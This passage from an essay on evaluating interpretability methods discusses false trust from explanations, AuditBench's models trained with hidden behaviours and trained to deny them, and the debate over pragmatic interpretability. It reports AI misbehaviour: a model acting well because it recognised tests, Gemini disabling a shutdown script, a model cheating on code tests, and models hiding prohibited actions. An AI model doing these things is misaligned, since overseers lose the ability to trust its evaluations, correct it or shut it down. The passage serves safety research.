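On a knowledge test afterwards, Lincroft and colleagues could not detect a difference of the size their study was designed to find, though they note that this doesn't show that the tools are equally good. The groups differed more clearly in how they used the tools. In the PatchLens group, 21 of 32 people wrote their own prompts, compared with one person in the other group, and the PatchLens group reported less mental effort. These are signs of engagement, but people can be more engaged without learning more. The study also concerned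 how language models work in general, so it doesn't show whether either technique helps someone understand a particular model's behaviour.

### Performance, trust and the feeling of understanding

Researchers can measure performance by counting correct answers and the feeling of understanding by asking people. Trust is harder to interpret, because an increase is good only if the model deserves it. In the original husky and wolf experiment, researchers asked people whether they trusted the classifier before and after seeing explanations. Since the classifier relied on the background, a good explanation should have lowered their trust. Colin and colleagues instead asked people to predict a model's output. Those predictions are right or wrong however good the model is.

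*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures misplaced trust directly:

false trust = wrong answers that users judged correct / all answers that users judged correct

Suppose users accept 40 of a model's answers and 10 of those are wrong, so their false trust is 25%. With explanations, they accept 60 answers, of which 24 are wrong, so false trust rises to 40%. They accept six more right answers and 14 more wrong ones. Researchers who measured only how often users accepted the model's answers would judge the explanations a success.

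In the study, one kind of explanation persuaded people to accept wrong answers, producing far more false trust than the others. False trust was lowest when people saw both the strengths and weaknesses of an answer. These explanations address whether an answer is right, not how the model reached it. But a language model's account of its own reasoning usually covers both, and readers can easily take a good argument for the answer as evidence about the model.

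People may also respond to the mere presence of an explanation. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which people treated explanations as a general sign of competence instead of judging each one by its content. It also describes a neuroradiology study in which GPT-4's detailed, fluent reasons led people to defer to its recommendations even when those recommendations were wrong. The paper recommends interrupting this habit, for example by making users consider why a recommendation might be wrong before they accept it.

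The effect of explanations on trust isn't always harmful. Lincroft and colleagues review studies of trust in language models and report that in some studies explanations brought people's trust closer to the warranted level, while in others they inflated it. They note that almost all the evidence about how users read explanations comes from methods that score the input. Few studies have tested whether people would trust a circuit diagram too much.

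### Agents that look for hidden behaviour

Experiments with people are expensive, and participants who have learned the answer can't take the same test again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore tested tools by giving them to an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it, then trained the models not to admit to it.

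The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat normally with a model, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each model and tool.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
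| Other ways of prompting the model or sampling its text | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same methods, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| A tool that alters the model's activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity did worse than the best prompting tools. With the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents, and made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. With the stronger kind, they lowered the success rate by between three and four percentage points.

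Internal tools did help in individual cases. On the version that was easiest to audit, the agent found a bias against regulating AI in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in eight with sparse autoencoder features. Some of the features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But the agent found the bias in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two prompting tools.

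Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to turn into a correct answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it:

- The agent used tools too little or badly. It never called one of the prompting tools in two thirds of the runs that offered it.
- Tools distracted the agent from better strategies. When it read the records of automated conversations, it tested the model only about a third as often as it did with ordinary chat. Half of those runs pursued ideas from the records, such as that the model wanted to preserve itself.
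- The agent had trouble getting from evidence to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

The tool meant to make models more honest fits this description less well. It often made models falsely confess to misbehaviour, and the agent then followed up on these confessions. An investigator who ignored the tool would have done better, so much of the problem was the evidence the tool produced.

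The success rates also depend on the set-up. Narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than behaviour that develops by itself. The main results all come from one base model, and the investigating agent was fairly small. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less help using tools. Such agents may also need the tools less, since Karvonen and colleagues found that frontier models gained nothing from similar ones.

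Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier test of the same kind, in which three of four human teams found the hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a model. Four teams and one model are too few to show much about which tools mattered.

### The explanation, its presentation or the user

An explanation may not help because it has missing or wrong information, because its presentation hides the information, or because the user doesn't know what to do with it. Each problem needs a different fix, and a usefulness score alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

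The heat maps of foxes probably lacked the information that people needed. Researchers can look for this problem by judging an explanation's content before giving it to a user. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly checked whether their tools' output was informative about the hidden behaviour while developing them. If the output passes that check and the agent still fails, the problem lies in the presentation or the agent.

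The clearest evidence about presentation comes from the prompting tools in AuditBench. On their own, the tools gave no improvement over ordinary chat, but with a helper model they raised the success rate by 16 to 23 percentage points. The helper model also generated more varied prompts than the agent would have written, so it added information as well as presenting it better. In Lincroft and colleagues' workshop, 10 of the 13 philosophy students said they were at most slightly familiar with heat maps, which researchers usually use to display the logit lens. Several asked for a more direct, token-by-token view.

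Users also differ in what they already know. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but opaque to experts in the model's subject, or the reverse. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not account for expertise in machine learning. Their leaf task illustrates why subject knowledge also matters. They recruited people who were not expected to know botany, and the maps drew attention to veins and leaf edges. A botanist might already look there and gain nothing from the map, or might recognise a pattern in the veins that others would miss.

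To separate the possible causes, an experiment would have to change one thing at a time. For instance, it could give the same maps to botanists and beginners, or give an agent the same features as a raw list and as a filtered summary. Studies of sparse autoencoder tools are still far from this, because they usually test one tool, in one format, on a few people who already know what a sparse autoencoder is.

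### Whether usefulness should replace understanding as the aim

Some researchers have responded to results like these by making usefulness the goal. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had turned away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They now choose problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and measure progress on proxy tasks, tests on current models that stand in for a problem with future ones.

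Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, because it had become good at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8%. They found this direction by comparing only two contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers knew very little about how Sonnet recognised tests, but they discovered that the 0% result was misleading.

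The Google DeepMind team also draws on its own disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 trying to make them reconstruct a model's activity more accurately with few active features. Afterwards, the researchers could not say what a smaller but still substantial error meant for understanding the model. They learned more from trying the autoencoders on tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on a few features to work better on unfamiliar inputs, but they mostly did not. The researchers still consider sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

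Researchers who investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down recommend trying simple methods first. They read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused by its instructions, which were to finish a set of maths problems and also to allow the shutdown. It could not do both. Once the prompt stated that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The researchers had proposed a cause and confirmed it by changing the prompt, without looking inside the network.

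This example suggests that the pragmatic view still aims for understanding but requires proof of it. Nanda and colleagues say that a proxy task can itself test understanding, for example by requiring a researcher to find a goal that others have hidden in a model, or to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. They also warn that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that detects only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

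Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, defended the older goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares the pragmatic approach to fixing broken software by changing settings until it works. The fix may hold for a while, but someone who doesn't know why it worked can't tell when it will fail. This matters for AI because future models will probably be very different from current ones. Gao also thinks looking at mechanisms can settle questions that are hard to answer from behaviour, such as whether a model is scheming against its developers.

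Gao argues that this research does have ways to measure progress. Researchers can replace the activity of part of a model with what its description predicts and check whether the model still performs well, or they can test circuits with stricter ablations. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests Gao's team can think of, so for now researchers have to compare methods using weaker tests. As evidence of progress, Gao cites circuits with only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, for behaviours roughly as complex as IOI. The IOI circuit has 26 attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao admits that the comparison is not quite fair, because the smaller circuits come from models trained to be easy to interpret.

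One reader replied to Gao that people cannot fully understand a model because it absorbs more of the world's detail than a person can hold in mind. Even to answer one question with certainty, the reader argued, a person would have to rule out any hidden structure elsewhere in the model that changes the answer. If Gao would accept good but incomplete evidence, the reader saw little difference between Gao's position and the pragmatic view. Another reader defended Gao, arguing that once developers use a signal from inside a model to decide how to train it, the model has an incentive to hide that signal, and that a deeper understanding may be harder to evade.

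In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh describes two scoreboards for interpretability, one for what researchers learn about a model and one for how much they improve some chosen number. Yogesh worries that when researchers pursue both, the second tends to dominate because it is easier to read. Looking inside a model is slow, and if that work also has to beat simpler methods on a task, researchers may drop lines of inquiry that would have taught them something. Yogesh concludes that researchers should commit to one scoreboard. That seems too strong, since finding a hidden goal counts as success on both. But the Sonnet audit does illustrate the distinction, because it clearly succeeded on the second scoreboard and added little to what anyone knew about how the model recognised tests.

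The two sides disagree more about how long the results will last than about today's experiments. An intervention that works on Sonnet 4.5 is useful for that model, but whether it works on a later one depends on whether the later model recognises tests in the same way. A score on the current task doesn't show whether it will. A complete account of the mechanism would help, but nobody has one for a model of that size.

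Anthropic has since moved closer to the pragmatic position. In 2025, Nanda and colleagues described Jack Lindsey's team there as exploring models freely and using objective tasks mainly as a final check. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has shifted from trying to explain networks fully, which has proved difficult, towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic's production monitoring already includes tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

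Lindsey gives several reasons why safety work needs interpretability now. One is the need to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment. Another is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so a model's written reasoning may reveal less in future. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up prohibited actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why. This often requires knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of its situation led it to act.

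For an investigation like this, an explanation is useful only if it identifies the right cause, so usefulness can't replace understanding. The scope has narrowed from a whole network to a single incident. Checking the answer is harder than in AuditBench, where the researchers had planted each behaviour and could mark the agent's guesses. The cause of a real incident isn't known in advance, so investigators have to test a proposed cause by changing it and running the model again, as Nanda and colleagues did with the shutdown instructions.
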